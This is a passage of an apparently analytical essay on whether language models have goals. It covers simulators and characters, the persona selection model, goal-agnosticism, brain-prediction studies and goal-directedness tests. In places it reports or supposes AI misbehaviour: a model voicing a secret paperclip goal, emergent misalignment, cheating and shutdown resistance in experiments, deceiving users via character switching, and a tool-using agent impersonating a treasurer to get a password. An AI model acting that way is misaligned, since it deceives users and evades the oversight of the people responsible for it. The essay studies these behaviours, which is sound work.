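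Even the loosest feedback loop can make the world more like a model's output. Suppose people use the word "delve" in one sentence per thousand and a model uses it in ten. Half of the next corpus comes from the model, and the next model learns the average rate, 5.5. Meanwhile, people move a tenth of the way towards the old model's rate, to 1.9. If this repeats with each generation, both rates approach 2.5. People then use "delve" two and a half times as often as they did at first, though the model's rate has changed more, falling to a quarter of what it was.

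This process does not reward a model for spreading the word. Whether a habit persists across generations of models depends on whether people copy it, which may have nothing to do with whether it makes text easier to predict.

### When a loop would produce a drive

Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to also produce a drive to change the world. Whether a loop would produce one depends on what the training procedure gives the model credit for.

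Take a chatbot that learns continually from its own conversations. It opens half of them with "How was your day?" and half with "Did you sleep well, yes or no?" Answers to the open question are long and varied, with an average loss of 30 nats. Answers to the closed one are yes or no equally often, with a loss of 0.69. Write π(q) for the probability that the chatbot asks question q, and ℓ(q) for its average loss on the answer. Its expected loss over all answers is

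Σ π(q) ℓ(q) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 15.3.

A small change to the weights can reduce this in two ways, as the product rule of calculus shows:

∇ Σ π(q) ℓ(q) = Σ π(q) ∇ℓ(q) + Σ ℓ(q) ∇π(q).

The term with ∇ℓ(q) covers better predictions of the answers to each question. The term with ∇π(q) covers asking the easy question more often. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering is the same one.)

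Ordinary next-token training on the transcripts includes only the learning term. It takes each question as given and adjusts the chatbot to predict the answer that followed. It may also train the chatbot on the questions, but the chatbot sampled those from its own probabilities, so the updates from them cancel out on average. If π(q) is the probability that the chatbot asks question q, the average update is proportional to Σ π(q) ∇ log π(q) = ∇ Σ π(q), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The chatbot therefore gets better at predicting what people say about their day but still asks about it half the time.

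If the developers instead used reinforcement learning, with the negative of the loss on the answer as the reward, the steering term would come back. The chatbot would learn to ask only the closed question, and its loss would fall to 0.69. Developers could get a similar result by running many continually learning chatbots and keeping the ones with the lowest loss. In both cases, the developers' procedure would reward or select a model for changing its data.

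A feedback loop alone does not give a language model a drive to reduce prediction error. Active inference assumes that an organism's actions reduce its prediction error, but in a language model that effect exists only if the training code includes it. A model might still come to value accuracy for some other reason, but a loop does not strengthen the case for that unless it rewards accuracy.

The drive would also be odd, because a chatbot could satisfy it by asking everybody yes-or-no questions. That would make its world more predictable, which Kulveit told Filan an active inference system would do by default. Animals do other things because evolution fixed some of their expectations, such as a normal body temperature. In Kulveit's account, these fixed expectations lead to learned ones that also work as goals, such as expecting to wear a sweater on a cold day.

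Kulveit agreed with Filan that pretraining has no equivalent of these fixed expectations. He suggested that later training might create something similar by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that such beliefs could be as fundamental, since people can remove the safety training from a very large model for less than $100. Kulveit replied that a person's fixed expectations are there from the start and influence everything the person learns afterwards, while fine-tuning patches a model that has already learned most of what it knows. So on his view, closing the loop would not by itself give a language model goals like an animal's.

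### What a body adds

Some of the leading theorists of active inference deny that current language models resemble organisms in the way that matters. In *Generating meaning* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark and Friston, argue that organisms learn about the world by acting in it to stay alive. Their internal models must capture how their own actions change what they sense, and each action tests those models. A language model learns passively from text. Pezzulo and colleagues think learning through action gives organisms a core understanding of the world and a sense that things matter.

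Kulveit and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the paper in 2023. They think the distinction is less fundamental than Pezzulo and colleagues suppose and may mostly disappear once models get quicker feedback on what their outputs do. This is a reasonable reply about understanding, because a system that can act and observe the result could find out whether sowing early causes good harvests. Kulveit told Filan that a system trained only on perception probably has trouble learning deep models of causality.

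The reply does much less to explain how anything could come to matter to a model. A feedback loop would let the model detect that a conversation went badly, but nothing in the loop makes that bad for the model. The weight updates don't, since training also adjusts the weights after good conversations.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) takes a position between these two. It argues that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own, which is to minimise the free energy it expects in the future. It also considers the objection that such an agent might be only a model of a self-governing creature, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that a real one needs a material body.

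How much this matters depends on what "goal" means. If having a goal means caring about an outcome, Pezzulo and colleagues have identified something that organisms have and that a language model trained on text has no obvious way to get. On the representational reading, the delivery robot that conditions on success has a goal, although it doesn't have to keep itself alive. Pezzulo and colleagues' account of how purposes arise in living things leaves open whether purposes can arise in other ways.

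### What happens in listeners' brains

Alexander's comparison assumes that human brains predict what comes next. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) tested this for words in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. People were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The easier a word was for people to predict, the higher the probability GPT-2 tended to give it (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). For example, given a passage about a photographer who threw down cookies "to try to entice the", people and GPT-2 both predicted "monkeys".

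Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people predict words in ordinary listening, since being able to guess when asked doesn't show that they do. Nine people with epilepsy, with electrodes on the surface of their brains, listened to the same podcast without being told to predict anything. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They fitted a linear model that used these numbers to estimate the activity at each electrode at various times before and after the word began. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the model's estimates were better than chance on average up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

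Goldstein and colleagues found further evidence in GPT-2's wrong predictions. When GPT-2 predicted one word and the speaker said another, listeners' brain activity matched the predicted word beforehand and the spoken word afterwards. Surprising words also produced more activity about 400 milliseconds after they began. The researchers concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

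Four years later, *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that the early signal could arise without any prediction by the brain. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so a statistical model can use the numbers for "Holmes" to estimate the brain's activity during the previous word, which was probably "Sherlock".

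To test this, they reproduced the main effects in three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. They then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the audiobook. A sound recording can't predict anything, yet the numbers representing the upcoming word could still be used to predict the sound before the word began, and more accurately when the word was easy to guess. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation, for example by removing word pairs that occurred more than once, but the effect in the sound recording remained when this was done.

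In another dataset, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. Neither the brain recordings nor the sound showed the advantage for easily guessed words, as one would expect if the brain signal reflected the structure of the speech.

The wrong guesses may have a similar explanation. GPT-2 bases its guess on the words the listener has just heard, so the numbers for the guessed word also carry information about those words, whether or not the listener made the same guess.

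Azizpour (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested for prediction in another way. If the brain activates a word in advance, the pattern of activity before the word should resemble the pattern after it. The two patterns showed no stable overlap, although the brain kept representing words the listener had already heard. These findings don't rule out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues note that reading times and brain responses after a word begins depend on even small differences in how predictable the word was. But this evidence is less direct, and some researchers think these effects reflect the effort of fitting a word into the sentence once it has arrived.

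### Why matching scores don't show a shared mechanism

Because language models are useful for modelling brain activity, people also infer that brains predict words. The better a model's internal states are for predicting the next word, the better they tend to match brain scans. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found a correlation of 0.847 between the two, using scans of five people listening to stories and 97 sets of internal states from language software.

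Antonello and Huth then tested two other explanations for how well each set of features matched the brain. A set's general usefulness, measured by how well it could reproduce the other sets, correlated with its match to the brain at 0.864. How well it could reproduce the internal states of an English-to-German translation program correlated with the match at 0.780. Nobody concludes from this that English speakers understand a story by translating it into German, and none of the five people scanned spoke German fluently. Antonello and Huth propose that predicting text is one good way to discover features of language that are useful for many tasks, and that a brain that understands speech needs many of the same features.

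Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a single model. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the last is the best at predicting the next word. If the brain represented predictions of the next word, that layer should explain something in the brain scans that the others don't. The ninth layer matched the brain best, and the twelfth explained nothing significant that the ninth didn't in any part of the cortex. They add that brain scans may be too coarse to detect word predictions, and that their results aren't evidence against predictive brains.

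Other findings seem more favourable to a shared mechanism. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used brain scans of 304 people and found that adding information about upcoming words improved the match between language models and brain activity. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) reports that the timing of brain activity follows the order of a model's layers. But Schönmann and colleagues showed that upcoming words carry information about earlier ones, which could explain the better match. Two systems that build up a sentence's meaning in stages might also go through those stages in a similar order without working in the same way.

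Two language models can produce similar outputs through different computations. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with Pythia, a model of about the same size. The probabilities the two models gave to people's sentence completions correlated at 0.92. Inside Pythia those probabilities rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply just before the output. A correlation of 0.79 between GPT-2 and human guesses therefore can't establish that a model and a brain share a method.

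Better prediction doesn't always make a model more like a human reader, either. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) report that early improvements made models better at predicting human reading times, but later ones made them worse. Current models train on far more text than people encounter. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million by the age of 12. A model therefore gives "Tupelo" a higher probability as Elvis Presley's birthplace than most readers would. It also keeps a near-perfect record of the text so far. People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but models' probabilities suggest only mild difficulty.

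In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied stricter tests to three collections of brain recordings. The model's internal states beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but no comparison passed when they also had to beat controls such as random numbers or the same states shifted in time. The tests could be passed, since in one collection the patterns from one recording session matched those from another. Jia limits the conclusion to the models and recordings in the study. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' results, Antonello (2026) recommends adding experiments that can identify causes, because this kind of matching only finds correlations.

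Even a perfect match between language models and brain recordings would leave open whether the models have goals. The people in these studies were listening or reading and couldn't change what came next. A model in pretraining can't change the text it predicts either. The claim that a language model is an agent is about what it does when it writes, and recordings of people listening to a podcast can't test that.

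## Predicting an agent and being one

Language models learn mostly from text written by people who wanted something, and much of that text is about other people who want things. A model that doesn't account for what they want predicts the text badly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story completed by a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for years. David gives her a lukewarm reference.

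Suppose that job references are lukewarm in 70% of stories where the referee secretly wants the job, and in 10% of other stories. In the first kind of story, a model that tracks what the referee wants can assign a lukewarm reference a probability of 70%, for an average loss of 0.61 nats at that point in the text. A model that doesn't track this and assigns 10% has an average loss of 1.64 nats. Pretraining reduces loss, so it favours models that represent people's aims.

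*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a good predictor has to model more than the author, because what people write depends on the world around them. The people in the training text are also often tired, mistaken or bad at chess, and an accurate model reproduces that, so better prediction doesn't mean predicting more effective agents.

### Three claims about one diary

Suppose someone gives a pretrained model the opening of a diary: "3 March. Nobody at the bank suspects me. I need the treasurer's password by Friday, so tomorrow I will". The model continues: "ring the new clerk and pretend to be the treasurer." That continuation is consistent with three different claims:

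- The model represents the diarist's goal. Something inside it stands for the fact that the diarist wants the password.
- The model imitates the diarist. It writes what a person with that goal would write.
- The model pursues the goal. It writes the sentence because doing so would help to get the password.

Changing the prompt can separate representing a goal from imitating the person who has it. If the prompt is a detective's notes on the diary, the model still has to represent what the diarist wants, but it now writes the detective's plan to warn the clerk.

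Suppose the diary's editor mentions in a preface that the clerk was working for the police. The diarist didn't know this, so a model that imitates him will still have him ring the clerk. A model whose goal was to get the password would have him ring someone else. Pretraining favours ringing the clerk, because it rewards matching the document, whether or not the people in it succeed.

Marks and colleagues tried something close to the diary on a real model. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard dangerous goal in stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded an interest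 in paperclips. More likely, the model supplied a secret goal that suited an AI character with something to hide. The reply is very weak evidence that the model pursues paperclips, though it is good evidence that the model can represent and imitate a schemer.

### When the diary has consequences

Suppose a developer now connects the diary to a program that carries out the actions in each entry by phone or email and adds the result to the page before the model writes the next entry. If the clerk refuses to help, a determined diarist would try someone else, so the model's next entry describes an email to the treasurer's assistant, and the entry after that describes a fake login page.

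The model's weights haven't changed, but the diary entries now depend on what has worked so far, and the system of model, diary and tools keeps finding ways round obstacles until somebody gives up the password. On the behavioural reading, that system has a goal. There is a good case that it has one on the representational reading too, because something inside the model represents the password and, through the tools, moves events towards obtaining it.

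Without the tools, the model also wrote the clerk's part and could make the clerk helpful or suspicious as the plot required, but with them the real clerk decides how to respond. Imitating the diarist can still differ from pursuing the diarist's goal. Diarists lose their nerve, and some confess, so an accurate model may have this one give up in the tenth entry. How far the system pursues the goal depends on how single-minded a character it is predicting and on how long the text stays in that character's voice.

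### Goals in the characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a pretrained model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The paper credits the idea to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who proposed it in a 2022 forum essay. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how a burglar moves without having his aims. On this view, the diarist wants the password, but the model would just as readily write the detective who stops him. Janus also doubts that the simulator is an agent whose one goal is to predict well, because pretraining does not reward it for the effects of its text.

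Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little a simulator commits to. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object doesn't choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They think characters work the same way. The conversation so far is compatible with a range of characters, and each new sentence narrows the range.

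"Role-Play with Large Language Models" concludes that the pretrained model has no authentic voice of its own and is "role-play all the way down". On this view, users who "jailbreak" a chatbot, or get it to break its rules, have brought out another character, not one that had really been there all along.

Role-played aims still have testable consequences. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Someone can expose the lies by posing as each customer in turn. A model that is merely making things up would give widely varying answers when asked to regenerate its reply.

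The comparison with twenty questions is weaker for current systems. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and many assistants now write private reasoning before they reply. A plan in that reasoning stays in place for the rest of the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes show that a model can sometimes choose a word in advance without writing it down.

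A more serious objection is that a role played without interruption, and with real effects, may be a goal of the deployed system. A user who sends money to a fraudster has lost it even if the fraudster was only a role played by a chatbot. Shanahan and colleagues partly accept this objection, writing that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".

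They present this mainly as a point about safety, but it also affects what "only a role" can mean. An actor who plays a burglar goes home after the show, and would stop mid-scene if the theatre caught fire, because the actor has aims of their own. The diary system's performance has no set end, and on Shanahan and colleagues' account nobody with other aims is behind the part. Calling its goal a role tells us that a different prompt would have produced a different goal, but it doesn't show that the system has no goal while the role continues. Shanahan and colleagues could still deny that the system cares about the password, since they hold that no conscious being is there to care.

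### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous researcher porby tries to define what the simulator lacks. Porby's *FAQ* calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that it keeps whatever its input. Second, randomly sampling its behaviour has a negligible chance of producing a capable, dangerous optimiser.

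The second condition rules out a machine with a switch that runs either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. This machine has no unconditional preferences, because everything it does depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is disastrous. In porby's comparison, a language model is like a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

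porby expects broad training to produce this property. Imagine a model that learns to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the aim of losing pieces leaks into its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training corrects them. Each aim ends up tied to the contexts where it belongs. As the training text takes in more people with conflicting aims, along with weather records and computer programs that have no aims at all, it becomes harder for any one aim to survive everywhere. The same reasoning gives a different answer for a model trained to predict only one person. porby says that such a model would not be goal agnostic, because that person's preferences would fit all of its training data.

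This is a plausible account of what pretraining does to the network, but it is less reassuring about any particular use, since people don't choose prompts at random. A self-driving taxi has no preferred destination, but once a passenger names one, it finds a way round every closed road. The diary prompt directs the model in the same way. porby accepts that the model's characters aren't goal-agnostic, and warns that strong goal-agnostic systems would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if people misused them. The benefit porby claims is only that somebody has to steer a goal-agnostic system towards harm, whereas an agent with a badly chosen goal of its own causes harm by default.

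### Accurate predictions of dangerous agents

Somebody might do that steering by accident. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, assumes for the sake of argument that developers have built a model that only predicts, and discusses how they could use it safely. It compares the training data to footage from cameras pointed at the world. In this comparison, a prompt is a piece of footage, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced it.

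Small changes to a prompt can change who seems to be writing. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this text may be the model's best attempt at a solution, or only a prediction of what such a report would claim.

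A more capable model might draw a worse conclusion from the same title. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to human researchers producing a real solution this year. Suppose it also assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a very powerful AI already existing in secret, and a 10% chance that such an AI, if it exists, would publish a solution. If a convincing solution appears in the prompt, the secret AI is then a hundred times as likely as the humans to have written it. To predict the next page accurately, the model has to predict what that AI would write, and if that AI is probably hostile, the page may be designed to manipulate whoever reads it.

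This example requires only an accurate imitation and a reader who acts on it, so the network doesn't need to have a goal. The quality of the imitation matters, because a weak model imitating a superintelligent schemer wouldn't be very cunning. But Hubinger and colleagues observe that one shouldn't trust even a human doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence. Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by estimating whether claims are true instead of continuing them.

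They therefore call it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI system, and recommend having it predict humans who work without advanced AI. Developers of ordinary chatbots go against this advice by having the model continue a conversation in which one speaker is an AI.

### The assistant as a character

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that when developers first had models play the helpful AI assistant in that conversation, there was no record of how such an assistant behaves. The developers supplied a short description, and the models had to fill in the rest. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots.

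In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist objects to training assistants to describe themselves as next-token predictors, because this confuses the model, which is the simulator, with the assistant, which is the character. It also encourages the character to think of itself as "merely predicting" and therefore as having no real preferences. If that is right, assistants have been trained to repeat the no-goals argument, and a chatbot's claim to have no goals is very little evidence either way.

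The character's statements about itself may also be wrong. A commenter on *the void* pointed out that models have cheated on tasks and resisted shutdown in experiments, although the assistant says, if asked, that it wouldn't resist. The character that training produces may therefore differ from the one the developers described.

Marks and colleagues develop a similar idea, the persona selection model. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example works as evidence about what the Assistant is like.

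This would explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Suppose that a model initially treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be competent and honest, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious, and that these characters would write insecure code in reply to an ordinary request with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 90% respectively. After a single example of insecure code, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 25%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, and the probabilities would hardly change. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the wider misbehaviour.

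Measurements of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how this activity changes as several models play different characters. The main direction of variation runs between the Assistant and characters unlike it. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as lying at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant, the model seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI. The same direction already exists in the pretrained versions of these models, so later training appears to have placed the Assistant among existing characters rather than built it from nothing.

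It is less certain how well a single character describes a current system. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (April 2026), nostalgebraist reported a subjective impression that assistants' personas have become less coherent as models have become more capable.

### Is there still a neutral simulator?

Even if the Assistant is a character with goals, the network that produces it might have different goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. The other end is a popular image of the network as a shoggoth, an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

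An intermediate possibility is that training has added a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose that a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could do this by playing Alice in general and switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never answers those questions. The system deceives its users although neither character does, so studying each character's intentions separately would not reveal the deception.

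Later training seems to leave the simulator unchanged in some respects. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as a line from a computer file and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem, as a pretrained model might.

In another experiment, the text was a message from a user about to flip a coin. On heads, the assistant would calculate a probability for two dice, and on tails it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference for the more agreeable task persisted across 50 versions of the experiment, while the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about 50%.

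This is a terrible forecast of a fair coin, with an average loss of more than 2 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even forecast. It resembles the traveller at the drinks machine whose "expectation" of tea is really a preference for it. A model that only predicted text should not do this, so the result counts against the view that Claude is still a pure simulator, but it doesn't establish that there is a shoggoth. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, but also that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters the network writes.

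Scott Alexander defended the simpler view in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), writing that training had left ChatGPT a simulator that only ever plays one character. But if that were literally true, it would be hard to say how the simulator was neutral. porby denies that a model trained to predict a single person is goal agnostic, and the same reasoning would apply to a model that always plays the Assistant. Claude's response to the request for a cat poem shows that Claude doesn't always play the Assistant, though the coin experiment suggests that it has moved in that direction. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their account to pretrained models for this reason, warning that further training might break down the distinction between simulator and character.

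Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to remain the main source of goals. Pretraining has already taught the network to model people who pursue aims, and adapting that ability is easier than building a new one. Developers also train assistants mostly on conversations, where they want the model to behave like a helpful person. But networks that start from random weights can learn to win at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so goals don't have to come from characters. Marks and colleagues think that much heavier reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't come from a character, although they saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less accurate. porby worries most about training that rewards only a distant result, because many different goals could lead to the same reward.

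### Which level has the goal?

These positions make claims about the network, the character it plays and the deployed system, which includes the prompt and any tools.

| Position | Network | Character | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | No goal after pretraining | Can have goals | Can act as an agent |
| Shanahan and colleagues | No goal after pretraining | Appears to have goals, as part of a role | With tools, can do as much harm as a real agent |
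| porby | No unconditional goal about the outside world | Can have goals | Depends on the prompt and later training |
| *Conditioning Predictive Models* | Assumes no goal beyond prediction | Can have dangerous goals | As dangerous as the agent it predicts |
| nostalgebraist | A simulator | The assistant can have preferences, which training leaves partly undefined | Makes no separate claim |
| Marks and colleagues | Undecided after later training | The Assistant has goals | Sometimes acts to bring about outcomes |

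The claims that a pretrained model has no goals and that the diary system is trying to get a password can therefore both be true. They conflict only if someone adds to the first that the system is harmless, or to the second that the network would have this goal whatever the prompt. The shoggoth and operating-system views do conflict, because both are about the network after later training. To decide between them, researchers would need to look for a goal that persists when the character changes.

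## Evidence about goals that does not turn on the word "prediction"

Some tests for goals apply equally to a mouse, a thermostat and a language model, and give the same result whether or not anyone calls the system a predictor. Most measure only behaviour, but some also measure what happens inside the system.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

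Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Experimenters could now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. Either change alone makes left the better choice. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to notice, but a mouse with a habit of turning right will not.

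A further experiment can separate the goal from the means. Suppose the experimenters start giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

This is a demanding test of the behavioural reading of "goal", because a system cannot pass it just by doing well in familiar conditions. A thermostat fails because, if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy, but the finished network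 has fixed weights and generally won't adapt.

A released language model also has fixed weights, but it can respond to changes described in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this ability against the objection that a system with fixed weights can't change its beliefs. If someone tells a model with access to a computer that the "delete" button now archives files, the model may start using the button differently. A model that does this reliably passes the test without further training.

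The test can also reveal influence that designers meant to rule out. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because extreme tastes are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably fit the user model to past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the user model would change, and so would the recommendations. Together, the system and the process that fits the user model would then be adapting to how the recommendations influence people, which is what the test is meant to detect.

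The result depends on which quantities the experimenter considers. Someone who tracked the mouse's position but not the cheese would conclude that the mouse's goal was to reach a certain square.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal. This is a further sense of "prediction", because the observer predicts and the system need not. They base the measure on Dennett's account of goals, so it also addresses the behavioural reading.

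Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about its goals gives each direction a probability of 50%, for an average log score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. A second observer assumes that the mouse values cheese. This observer gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its expected reward, as in the delivery robot's policy, and adjusts one number for how reliably the mouse pursues the reward. The best setting gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 80%, and the average score is

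0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is equally easy to predict from its effect on the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

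If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, a program can search a large family of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the version that scores a known goal on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. The score for reaching the target also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The agent still acted optimally, but hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search gave a higher score because it found a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares.

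A system always scores zero for goal-directedness towards outcomes it can't affect, so a weather forecaster scores zero for rain, as the no-goals argument implies. But the forecaster could get the maximum score for accuracy, because its reports affect how accurate it is. A forecaster that computes the posterior and is indifferent to its accuracy would get the same score, so a high score doesn't establish that anything in the system values accuracy.

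Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the "goal" can be to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. An observer has to look at some effect of the text, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

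The measure also covers only the conditions in which the observer has watched the system. A thermostat would score well, because a goal of keeping the room warm predicts when it switches on the heater. Yet it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments of this kind could separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. Another weakness is that the measure compares a goal only with chance. A description of the thermostat's sensor and switch would predict its behaviour at least as well as the goal does, and Dennett's standard considers such rival explanations.

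### Do models use the ability they have?

A clumsy system can look aimless on both tests, even though a bad chess player may be trying as hard to win as a good one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all of its relevant ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

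In March and April 2025, researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several tasks involving simulated blocks. In one task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10%, and the researchers told the model in the prompt that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. To find out how well a model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

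Suppose two random blocks give a tower of 15 cm, a model's measuring ability should let it average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by fully using the skill it has.

Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to build equal towers, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built unequal towers from its inaccurate figures. The researchers ruled out the length of the text as the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Models kept roughly the same ranking across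 tasks, including one in which the tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up.

The score differs from ordinary performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a configuration the researchers specified. But it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the configuration, while the software replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

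Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues describe this as motivation. It could equally be imitation, since a model that has learned how people work when they think a task is pointless would also take fewer measurements. Either way, the finding concerns the behavioural reading and doesn't show whether the model cares about the tower.

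Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal they had stated in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that pursued those aims would stop measuring early. A low score could therefore reflect either a weak goal or a competing one. The models tested are much less capable than today's, so their scores are now less useful than the method.

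### Looking inside a language-model agent

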